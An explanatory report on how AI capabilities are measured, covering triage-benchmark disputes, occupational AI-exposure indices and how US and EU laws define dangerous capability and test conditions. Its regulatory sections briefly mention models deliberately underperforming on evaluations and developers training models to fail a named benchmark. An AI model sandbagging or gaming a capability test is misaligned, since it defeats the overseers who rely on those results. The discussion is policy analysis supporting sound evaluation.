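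The network also asks evaluators to record every change they made to the test, including the settings they rejected, with the reason for each change and its effect. Readers can then see how many prompts evaluators tried before getting a score, and whether they put similar effort into both models in a comparison. These records help other people repeat the work, although the network warns that answers vary even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words.

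### What a failed test shows

How much a failure shows depends on how likely the test was to reveal the capability if the model had it. Let c be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and e the probability that the test would bring it out. If a model without the capability always fails, then after a failure

P(capability | failure) = c(1 − e) / [c(1 − e) + 1 − c].

Suppose that, before testing, there is a 50% chance that a model has a capability. If the model fails a crude test that would reveal the capability 40% of the time when it is present, there is still a 37.5% chance that the model has it. If the model fails a thorough test that would reveal it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%.

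If e is zero, the failure shows nothing. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles used by Shojaee and colleagues had no solution, because the boat was too small for six or more pairs of travellers, yet every response to them was scored as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) noted the same flaw. This doesn't undermine the results on the other puzzles. On two of those, Shojaee and colleagues put a method for finding the solution into the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same level of difficulty, so not knowing the method can't fully explain the failures.

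The argument over ChatGPT Health is less clear-cut. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked the tool to choose one of four letters, including A (monitor at home), C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) and D (go to the emergency department now). They told it to use only the information in the message and to answer even if it would normally ask questions. Four of the patient descriptions were clear emergencies, two of a severe asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each condition was described once with findings such as laboratory results and once without. The tool chose C in 33 of 64 responses to these descriptions (51.6%), and 28 of the 33 were about asthma.

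Pulse, a British publication for health professionals, reported OpenAI's objection that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product. One of the journal's reviewers had already raised a similar concern and, according to the *Peer Review File*, suggested letting the tool answer freely and then sorting its answers into the four categories. The researchers kept the lettered choices and listed them as a limitation. They defended their standard wording to another reviewer, saying it was less realistic but helped isolate causes. They also thought real patients' messages would probably be less complete, so the tool was unlikely to do better with them.

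Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. They first wrote their own asthma case and varied only the answer format. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 4, 6 and 0 of 25 runs, respectively, when they had to choose a letter, but in every run when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

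The team then ran six models on the original study's 60 descriptions, and the overall pattern reversed. The table gives the share of all answers within the acceptable range and, for the four emergencies, the share of answers that weren't urgent enough.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable, all cases (%) | Not urgent enough, emergencies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8 | 17 |
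| Original | Free text | 80.6 | 35 |
| As a patient might write | Free text | 78.7 | 50 |
| As a patient might write | Letter | 84.4 | 21 |

With the patient's wording, the models did worse on emergencies when they could answer freely. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted all the free answers into letters, and every emergency answer that didn't get the correct letter got a C. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for instance, a glucose reading was high. No letter fits that advice well. But the models wrote new answers for each format, so the experiment can't separate a change in their advice from a change in how the scorers read it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this. An earlier version of their paper blamed the format and "not model capability", and they narrowed the title to "not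 only model capability".

Their evidence shows that the failure rate can depend heavily on the format. They tested general models, not ChatGPT Health, so it doesn't show that the product is safe. The letter format alone also can't explain the product's failures, because the product chose D in the other 31 emergency responses. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as strokes, its advice was always urgent enough.

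The 51.6% is still a poor estimate of how often the tool would miss emergencies in ordinary use. It is based on only four descriptions of two conditions, each presented in 16 variants. A reviewer pointed out that the variants made little difference to the advice, so the 64 cases provide much less information than 64 separate emergencies would.

One failure persisted in every format. When the asthma case came without objective findings, ChatGPT Health chose C in 15 of 16 responses, and the six models usually fell short of D too, whether they answered with a letter or in their own words. As with Nim, a failure that persists across formats is better evidence of a real weakness. However, the three physicians who set the original answers agreed that the asthma cases required a D, and the physician who checked the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not. More physicians would have to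 judge those cases before anyone could say whether the models or the answer key were wrong. Researchers would also have to let the tool ask questions to learn how it handles real emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patients' replies in advance, so that every model gets the same information if it asks.

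## Job exposure estimates and the tools they assume

Economists who study how AI will affect jobs have to consider thousands of tasks, too many to test one by one under controlled conditions. Many instead split each job into tasks, have people or language models rate each task, and average the ratings. The result is the job's occupational exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up under stated assumptions. Changing the assumption about which tools the worker has can raise the number of Americans counted as "exposed" more than tenfold.

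### The 2023 rubric

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the ratings that many later studies build on. They took 19,265 tasks from O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor, and asked whether AI could at least halve the time a worker needs for each one. The quality had to stay the same, meaning that whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. Each task got one of three labels:

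- no exposure, if AI couldn't halve the time at the same quality
- direct exposure, if a language model alone could, through a product like ChatGPT
- exposure with further software, if the model alone couldn't but software built on top of it could. (This includes tasks that need image tools.)

If e₁ is the share of tasks with direct exposure and e₂ the share that needs further software, the three summary measures are

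α = e₁

β = e₁ + 0.5 × e₂

ζ = e₁ + e₂.

Eloundou and colleagues gave the second group half credit in β because building the software takes extra investment. Based on human ratings, α was 15% of all tasks, β was 31% and ζ was 47%. Based on GPT-4's ratings, the figures were 14%, 35% and 56%. The assumption about software matters even more in the count of workers. According to the human ratings, 3% of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone, but up to 49% have at least half exposed once the software exists.

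The human raters and GPT-4 agreed only slightly more often than chance about which tasks a model could speed up alone. Their labels matched for 81% of tasks, but about 75% would have matched by chance because both gave this label to only about one task in seven. They agreed on 82% of tasks about whether AI could help either alone or with additional software, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The estimate that assumes the least technology is therefore less reliable than the one that also counts additional software.

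### A job with ten tasks

Suppose the manager of a small veterinary clinic has ten tasks that fill a 40-hour week. The ratings and hours are invented.

| Rating | Tasks | Number | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exposure | Writing to clients, editing leaflets | 2 | 4 |
| Exposure with further software | Booking appointments, sending invoices, ordering supplies, summarising patient records | 4 | 12 |
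| No exposure | Greeting clients, calming animals, cleaning, training staff in person | 4 | 24 |

If every task counts equally, α is 20%, β is 40% and ζ is 60%. If a job counts as exposed when its score is above 50%, this job is exposed only under ζ. Weighting the tasks by hours lowers the scores to 10%, 25% and 40%, so the job is not exposed under any of the three.

None of these figures measures the share of time saved. If AI exactly halves the time each exposed task takes, the manager saves 2 hours a week with a chatbot alone and 8 hours with all the extra software.

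### Conditions the ratings leave open

The rubric describes a worker with average expertise in the job and a laptop, but it doesn't specify how skilled the worker is at using AI. The raters were the researchers and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that this group didn't come from a wide range of occupations. The raters probably knew better than most office workers how to get good results from a model, so their ratings may reflect more skilled use than the default.

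The rubric also doesn't say how the worker should check the output. If a one-hour task takes 15 minutes with AI and 10 minutes to check, AI has more than halved the time. If checking takes 20 minutes, the total is 35 minutes and the task isn't exposed. Raters had to guess how long checking would take in jobs they had never done. In one of its examples, the rubric labels prescribing medication as exposed with further software, even though the doctor still has to make the final decision.

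These estimates don't account for the cost of integrating the software. A task qualifies for the second kind of exposure if the software it needs is "easy to imagine". A spreadsheet add-on and a system connected to a hospital's patient records both get half credit in β, although the second could cost far more and take years to approve.

Finally, the ratings describe the AI of early 2023. They are based on an imagined model that could take in only 2,000 words of text and had no information about the previous year, so summarising a longer document or looking up current facts on the web counted as needing additional software. Ordinary chatbots now do both, so many of these labels are out of date, as generally happens with capability claims.

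### Credit for software that doesn't exist yet

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) measured how much these choices matter. They had seven open-weight models rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks, using a rubric updated for 2026. The imagined AI can browse the web and use standard office software but has no connection to a company's internal systems. Before rating a task, each model read recent news and research about it, split it into steps and identified the one that takes the most time. A task doesn't count as exposed if AI can't speed up that step.

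The researchers then varied the credit for tasks that need further software, which β fixes at one half. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5. The last column uses the new ratings, adjusted to fit how people use Anthropic's Claude.

| Credit for further software | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings | 2026 ratings, adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
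| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Using the 2023 ratings, the count rises from about 4% of workers with no credit for future software to about 57% with full credit, even though the task ratings stay the same. The count varies less with the new ratings because the models put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the middle group, compared with 41% in 2023. Six of the seven models also rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had. The new ratings therefore show higher exposure than the 2023 ratings if future software gets no credit, and lower exposure if it gets full credit.

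Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit an exposure index should give for software that may not exist yet, because the right amount depends on the purpose of the index. That is true of a single all-purpose index, but someone interested in a particular date can forecast part of the answer by estimating how likely the software is to exist by then and what it will cost.

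The rubric, models and instructions all changed together, and no outside group of workers checked the labels, so the new ratings aren't a correction of the old ones. The seven models are also fairly small, and they rated what larger models could do.

### Estimates from observed use

Another approach is to look at what people already do with AI. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analysed 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to work activities such as gathering information or editing text. In simplified form, an occupation's score is

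Σ wⱼ × cⱼ × sⱼ,

where the sum covers activities that make up at least 0.05% of Copilot use. Here wⱼ is the importance of activity j to the occupation, cⱼ is the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task, and sⱼ is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. Because the scores depend heavily on the 0.05% cut-off, the researchers consider them better for comparing occupations than as absolute levels. The users also needn't work in the occupation. A parent who asks Copilot to explain fractions can add to the score for teachers.

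In March 2026, Anthropic published a stricter measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if AI could speed it up, according to the 2023 ratings, and Claude users do it often enough at work. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works on the task with Claude gets half. Programmers would therefore score only 50% if they used Claude for every task but always worked alongside it.

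These rules help explain why the figures for computer and mathematical occupations differ so much. The 2023 ratings put 94% of their tasks within reach of AI. Anthropic found that Claude covered 33%, which leaves out work done with other companies' products. Microsoft's study of its workplace chatbot, *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), gives the same group an applicability score of 0.64, which isn't a share of tasks.

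Anthropic (2026) also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users on how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than observed exposure and lower than the theoretical ratings. But about 30% of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and people who use Claude regularly may find it more useful than their colleagues would.

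The measures agree better on which occupations are most exposed than on how exposed they are. The 2023 ratings have an employment-weighted correlation of 0.73 with Microsoft's 2025 scores. Their correlation is 0.64 with Anthropic's observed exposure, and 0.66 and 0.69 with the two versions of the 2026 ratings in the table. The measures agree less on how exposure relates to pay. Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure generally rises with wages, but Tomlinson and colleagues found only a weak relationship (0.13). In the unadjusted 2026 ratings, average exposure is nearly four times as high in the best-paid fifth of workers as in the worst-paid fifth.

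Some of this agreement is built into Anthropic's measure, because a task that the 2023 raters gave no exposure can't add to it, however often people use Claude for that task. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of AI exposure and working conditions, therefore doesn't treat such a hybrid score as independent evidence of adoption. Anthropic's usage data provide a better check, with 97% of observed Claude use going to tasks rated as exposed in 2023, although these make up only a little over half of all tasks.

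### Graded work and cognitive profiles

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, directly tests the quality of the work, which ratings and usage records do not measure. Epoch AI describes GDPval's 1,320 tasks as real work products, such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations, from 44 well-paid and mostly digital occupations. An expert in the field sees the task and ranks two unlabelled products, one by a model and one by a professional. In updated results, the best model won or tied about 74% of these comparisons.

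When a model's work is compared with a professional's, the score can depend heavily on whether ties count. A model with 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 40% but wins or ties 70% of the time. An employer who only needs work as good as a professional's can use the 70% figure, but would still have to find the 30 outputs that were worse.

The most recent scores come from a version run by Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* has Claude Opus 5.5 in first place with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These are Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns the results of head-to-head contests into points. On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads another by d points should win a share of

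1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests, counting a tie as half a win. The leaderboard sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, so Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of the time against it, but only about 51% against Kimi K3.1 Pro. The ratings don't show how often any of them would beat a professional. They also can't be compared with scores from before September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) reset the scale.

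GDPval's graders judge the quality of the work, while the exposure rubric is based on how long a task takes at a fixed quality. A model could lose most GDPval comparisons and still halve the time a task takes if its drafts are easy to fix. GDPval also covers mostly digital jobs, so its results are weak evidence about the clinic manager, who spends 24 hours a week on tasks that need physical presence.

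In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues argue that expert ratings of AI go out of date quickly, and that usage records show only how people use today's systems. Workers know their own jobs better than they know AI, so the researchers asked 410 employees what their work requires. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job and divided 100 points among the mental abilities each activity needs, such as language, planning or memory for facts.

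Separately, the team estimated the abilities of six models from Google and OpenAI using 19,535 test questions. Two language models had labelled each question with the abilities it requires and how much of each. The suitability of a model for an activity is then

log S = Σ wₖ × cₖ,

where wₖ is the importance of ability k and cₖ is the model's level of it on a logarithmic scale.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on all 18 work activities. The models' ranking hardly changed between activities, partly because employees gave high weights to much the same abilities in nearly all of them. The models were strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and reasoning about actions and objects.

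The scores show which model suits an activity better, but not whether it can do the activity. If an activity depends equally on language and planning, a model with levels of 6 and 2 gets the same score as one with 4 in both. But if the activity requires a planning level of at least 3, only the second model can do it. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which arises because employees rated how important each ability is, not how much of it they need. They also tested the models with mostly text-based questions and without scaffolds, which they note can make up for some of a model's weaknesses. Their results are therefore closer to a measure of direct exposure than of exposure with further software.

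### Exposure and adoption

About a quarter of US businesses used AI in late 2026, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in December. Gallup found that 16% of US employees used it at work every day in the third quarter, and 53% at least a few times a year. These figures can seem to contradict an estimate that AI could speed up half of all tasks, but they answer a different question. Exposure is about what would happen if workers had the tools, while adoption also depends on whether they have them and choose to use them:

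share of work done with AI = exposure × access × uptake.

If AI could speed up 40% of all work, but only 30% of workers have suitable tools and they use them for half of their exposed work, then AI is involved in 6% of all work. This assumes that workers with and without access have equally exposed jobs. Doubling access would double that share without any change in exposure.

Anthropic gives the example of authorising drug refills. This task is directly exposed under the 2023 ratings, but Anthropic hadn't seen anyone use Claude for it. Laws, missing software connections and the need for a person to verify the result can all delay the use of a tool that works.

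However, if workers still don't use a well-integrated tool after a year, despite having every reason to save time, the raters probably overestimated its value. An uplift trial comparing workers with and without the tool would be a better test than adoption. If the trial showed that the tool cut task time by only 20%, including the time spent checking its output, the task wouldn't meet the rubric's standard, however many people used the tool.

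High use doesn't prove exposure either. In the 2026 ratings adjusted to Claude use, 304 of the 1,288 tasks that people visibly used Claude for are rated as having no exposure. Many of these tasks include some writing but are mostly other work. A nurse might use AI for notes every day without halving the time spent on patient care.

### Reading exposure as job loss

News reports often turn exposure into a forecast of unemployment. The index described in Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) measures observed exposure, and the article itself says the index shows "limited evidence" of an effect on joblessness so far. Anthropic invited this reading by calling its index a measure of "displacement risk". Eloundou and colleagues were more careful, saying that their measure doesn't distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them.

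The same exposure score can be consistent with different staffing needs. With all the extra software, AI saves the clinic manager 8 of 40 hours. If a chain of clinics has five such managers and the same amount of work as before, four could now do it all. But if the lower cost lets the chain take on 25% more work, it needs all five.

Job exposure estimates have been wrong before. Anthropic cites a well-known study that identified about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily.

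Exposure can still help researchers find where jobs are being lost. Anthropic found no clear difference in how unemployment had changed since late 2022 between the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and workers with none. But workers aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in a highly exposed occupation, a result that was only just statistically significant. Some may have stayed in education or taken other jobs, so the drop doesn't measure how many people AI put out of work.

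### Which measure for which decision

A government planning a two-year training programme should give substantial credit for further software, because companies may have built it by the time the trainees look for work. It should also check which occupations stay exposed when the credit is lower, since those are safer choices. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the version without usage data for describing what AI can do. Claude's users are concentrated in well-paid office jobs, and adjusting the ratings to reflect their usage puts only 0.5% of the worst-paid fifth of workers in highly exposed occupations, compared with 4.7% under the 2023 ratings. A programme using the adjusted version could overlook low-paid workers whom AI will affect later.

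Observed use is the better starting point for forecasting unemployment over the next year, because software that nobody has yet is unlikely to replace many workers in that time. For every 10-point increase in observed exposure, the US government's projection of job growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower. The 2023 ratings alone show no such relationship. This difference is only modest support for relying on observed use, because the government projection is itself a forecast. Anthropic's method could also miss a rise in unemployment of much less than one percentage point among exposed workers, so a forecaster should follow hiring data as well.

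An employer deciding whether to buy a product needs results from its own work, because a national average includes tasks its staff don't do and software it doesn't own. If the clinic manager's time costs $30 an hour, a chatbot that saves 2 hours a week is worth about $3,100 a year. The extra software saves another 6 hours a week, worth about $9,400 a year, so an integration that costs $20,000 would take more than two years to pay for itself. The clinic could use cognitive profiles to choose which products to try, then borrow GDPval's method and have someone compare invoices and letters without knowing which AI helped to write. It should also time the work, including the checking, because 30 minutes of corrections a day would cancel the chatbot's saving.

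## Legal definitions of capability and the conditions they leave open

Lawmakers have to write rules for AI models that nobody has built yet. A law about models that can carry out cyberattacks, for example, has to address how to treat a model that fails as released but succeeds after further training. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have tried several definitions since 2023. Most don't specify the test conditions, and some barely mention capability.

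### The revoked US order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), dealt with conditions more directly than the laws that followed it. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that does very well, or "could be easily modified" to do very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. One such task is automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets.

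The words "could be easily modified" bring fine-tuning into the definition, but they don't specify who does the modifying or what it may cost. A criminal group could easily spend $10,000, while most teenagers couldn't. An engineer might also easily make changes that a novice couldn't make however much they spent.

The order's definition explicitly covered models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against dangerous use, so a model that could write malware but refused to still counted. It didn't mention tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget or the date of the test.

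President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.

### High-impact capabilities in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The European Commission can also assign a model to the class, for example after a warning from a panel of scientists.

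The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This relative standard doesn't go out of date as a fixed score would. But it requires comparing models, and the Act doesn't specify whether evaluators should give them all the same prompt or tune the setup for each, a choice that can change the ranking.

An annex, reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, lists what the Commission should consider. One item covers the number of tasks the model can do "without additional training", its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The first factor concerns the model as released, and the second concerns what it could become. The annex doesn't rank these factors, and the item doesn't mention safeguards or a budget for the test.

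The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which incorporates the changes, still classifies models by their high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities, so many providers will never have to argue about what the term means.

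### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of its capabilities. The law then addresses capability by requiring frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess their own thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws, gives the full text.

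Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For biological and similar weapons, expert-level assistance is enough. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so writing attack code for a closely involved human hacker would not meet that part of the definition.

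An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers folded that definition into "catastrophic risk". As a result, the law leaves the conditions of capability tests almost entirely to developers. Two parts of the text still limit their choice. The risk has to be foreseeable, and deploying a model includes making it available for "modification". A developer that publishes a model's weights would therefore struggle to argue that fine-tuning was unforeseeable.

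In defining added risk, the law also disregards information that people could already find in much the same form from a source other than another foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous output by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer. This helps prevent many small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed.

New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. Governor Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act isn't yet in force and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The original also had a cost test, applying to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing, according to MultiState's *New York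 Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

New York's act differs from California's in two ways that could affect test conditions. The amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle capability thresholds. The act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the department might be able to specify conditions that California leaves to the developer.

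### The US voluntary framework of August 2026

The current US federal approach relies on secret tests. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model under development qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

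*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said the government had completed the framework by its August deadline. The framework covers only cybersecurity, and developers can decline to take part.

The order doesn't specify whether the NSA should fine-tune a model, remove its safeguards or give it tools. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass or fail a particular test, but it also prevents outsiders from interpreting the result. A model that isn't on the list may have scored below the threshold under demanding conditions or easy ones, or its developer may never have submitted it.

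The table shows which conditions each text fixes.

| Text | Fine-tuning | Tools | Budget | Safeguards | Time of assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (revoked) | Counts if "easily" done | Silent | Silent | Disregarded | Silent |
| EU AI Act | Ability to learn new tasks is a factor | Access to tools is a factor | Silent | Silent | Silent in the definition |
| California SB 53 | Adds to training compute, otherwise up to developer | Up to developer | Up to developer | Up to developer | By deployment, and usually every three months for internal use |
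| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California, subject to state rules | Same | Same | Same | As in California |
| Order 14409 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Before release |

### A model that passes after $10,000 of fine-tuning

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that completes 5% of a set of simulated network attacks. After someone spends $10,000 on fine-tuning, it completes 60% without human help. Suppose also that everyone agrees a model that completes 50% is dangerous. The next table applies each text to two versions of this case, which differ in how much computation the company used to train the model.

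| Text | Trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Effect of the fine-tuned result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (revoked) | Probably applies | Probably applies | Decisive, if $10,000 counts as easy |
| EU AI Act | Presumed to apply | Presumed to apply | None on the presumption |
| California SB 53 | Doesn't apply | Applies | Depends on the developer's framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Doesn't apply | Applies | Depends on the framework and any state rules |
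| Order 14409 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the revoked order makes the answer depend on the fine-tuned result. Under the EU Act, the company has extra duties in both versions because it used more than 10²⁵ operations to train the model. If it had used fewer, someone would have to decide whether the model matched the most advanced ones. A model that is very good at hacking after fine-tuning may still be far behind them overall.

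California's law doesn't cover the smaller model, even though it is just as dangerous after fine-tuning. The law does cover the larger one, but the developer's framework might require tests only of the model as released. The company could then follow its framework and still report a score of 5%. It would have trouble defending a public assurance that the risk was low, because the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

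The person who did the fine-tuning probably has no duties under the California law, because the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet its threshold, and $10,000 buys only a tiny fraction of that. If the original company doesn't test for this kind of modification, nobody is required to test the dangerous version.

### Training compute as a substitute

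Thresholds for training compute let lawmakers avoid deciding how to test a model. They also have some practical advantages, set out in California's instructions for reviewing its definitions. The instructions call for a simple way to decide whether the law applies, which developers can use before training and outsiders can check. A capability test can't be used before training, because there is no model to test yet.

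Order 14110 explicitly used compute as a stand-in for capability in a provision on foreign customers who rent American computers to train models useful for cyberattacks. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to define the technical conditions that gave a model this potential. Until then, the provision applied to models that needed more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The smaller model in the test case would therefore have met the order's main definition but not this one.

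Compute thresholds can count fine-tuning, as California's and New York's do, without reflecting how much it improves a model's capability. Suppose a chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then $10,000 pays for 4,000 hours, or about 6 × 10²¹ operations. That is 0.006% of the 10²⁶ threshold, so the fine-tuning could take a model over the threshold only if the model was already very close to it. Yet in the test case, the fine-tuning raises the success rate from 5% to 60%.

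The thresholds also don't count the computation used to run a model, which can greatly raise its success rate, as in AISI's tests with larger token budgets. MIRI has estimated how much of this computation can make up for less training. By that estimate, an attack that uses $10 of computing on a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would cost about $250 on a model trained with a tenth as many, too few for California's law to apply. A well-funded attacker could easily pay that, though extra computation won't always make up for less training.

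A fixed threshold can also eventually cover too many models. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the AI Act, assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warn that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They suggest raising the threshold, making it easier for companies to contest the presumption, and exploring thresholds based on capability.

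The Act already requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary (ai-act-law.eu). An internal note from early 2026 made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

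Compute thresholds therefore work better for deciding who has to run tests than for judging what a model can do. Even then, they will miss some dangerous models. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation.

### How the EU Code of Practice sets conditions

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that EU regulators will assume that companies following it comply with the Act. The Code's Appendix 3 describes test conditions in much more detail than any of the definitions above.

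The appendix requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test setting, which calls for large enough samples and repeated runs with different prompts and safeguards. For external validity, which the international network's guidance also calls for, evaluators can record how the test differs from the real world. Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

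The Code's rules on elicitation are more specific. Companies must use state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk of under-elicitation and of a model deliberately underperforming. The Code's examples are fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting rate limits, scaffolds, tools and the amount of computing used during the test. At a minimum, companies must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the relevant risk scenario. They must also match the setting in which they expect people to use the model, including its scaffold and tools.

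In the test case, the Code would probably require the company to fine-tune the model, because the weights are public and a plausible attacker could afford $10,000. If the company instead offered the model only through a chat product, ordinary users couldn't fine-tune it, but the company would still have to consider someone who stole the weights.

The Code defines "model" to include versions with few or no safeguards, where those versions contribute to the risk. Evaluators must have suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to fix refusals and software faults that would artificially lower the score. Companies must separately test how well their safeguards withstand attack.

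It also requires a company to complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market, and to revise its report if new tools, further training or more computing at the time of use materially change what the model can do. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report at least every six months. A company whose customers start running an old model with a far better scaffold may therefore have to reassess it, even though the model's training compute hasn't changed.

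The Code still doesn't set a budget for the attacker that a company should assume in elicitation. Its glossary describes a team of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, but that description is for deciding how well to protect the company's own computers. The company writes the risk scenarios for elicitation itself and could choose a poorly funded attacker, although the requirement to use state-of-the-art methods limits how much it would gain by doing so.

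Another gap arises because a company doesn't need outside evaluators for a model it considers as safe as one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks, among other conditions. If those benchmarks don't include fine-tuning, a model like the one in the test case could look safe. The company would still have to consider any known differences that might increase the risk, but it may not know of any.

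The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation. A company that has tested with a setup much stronger than its likely attackers could use should count that towards the margin.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight AI developers reported about elicitation with what the appendix requires. It records practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in tests concerning chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The British government's AI Security Institute also matches attackers' resources, using elicitation experiments to model threat actors.

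### Precise conditions and open wording

Open wording can still apply after the technology changes. "Easily modified" would cover a cheap new way of training a model, for example. But companies could disagree in good faith about whether a modification that costs $10,000 is easy, and a court might not settle the question until years after the weights were public. Governor Hochul had a similar concern about the original RAISE Act, which she thought would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity".

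Precise conditions make it clear what companies must do, but companies can design around them. The temporary rule in Order 14110 applied only to training on a large cluster of computers in a single data centre. A company that divided the work between two sites could have argued that the rule didn't apply. If a law named a particular benchmark, a developer could train a model to do badly on it without making the model much safer.

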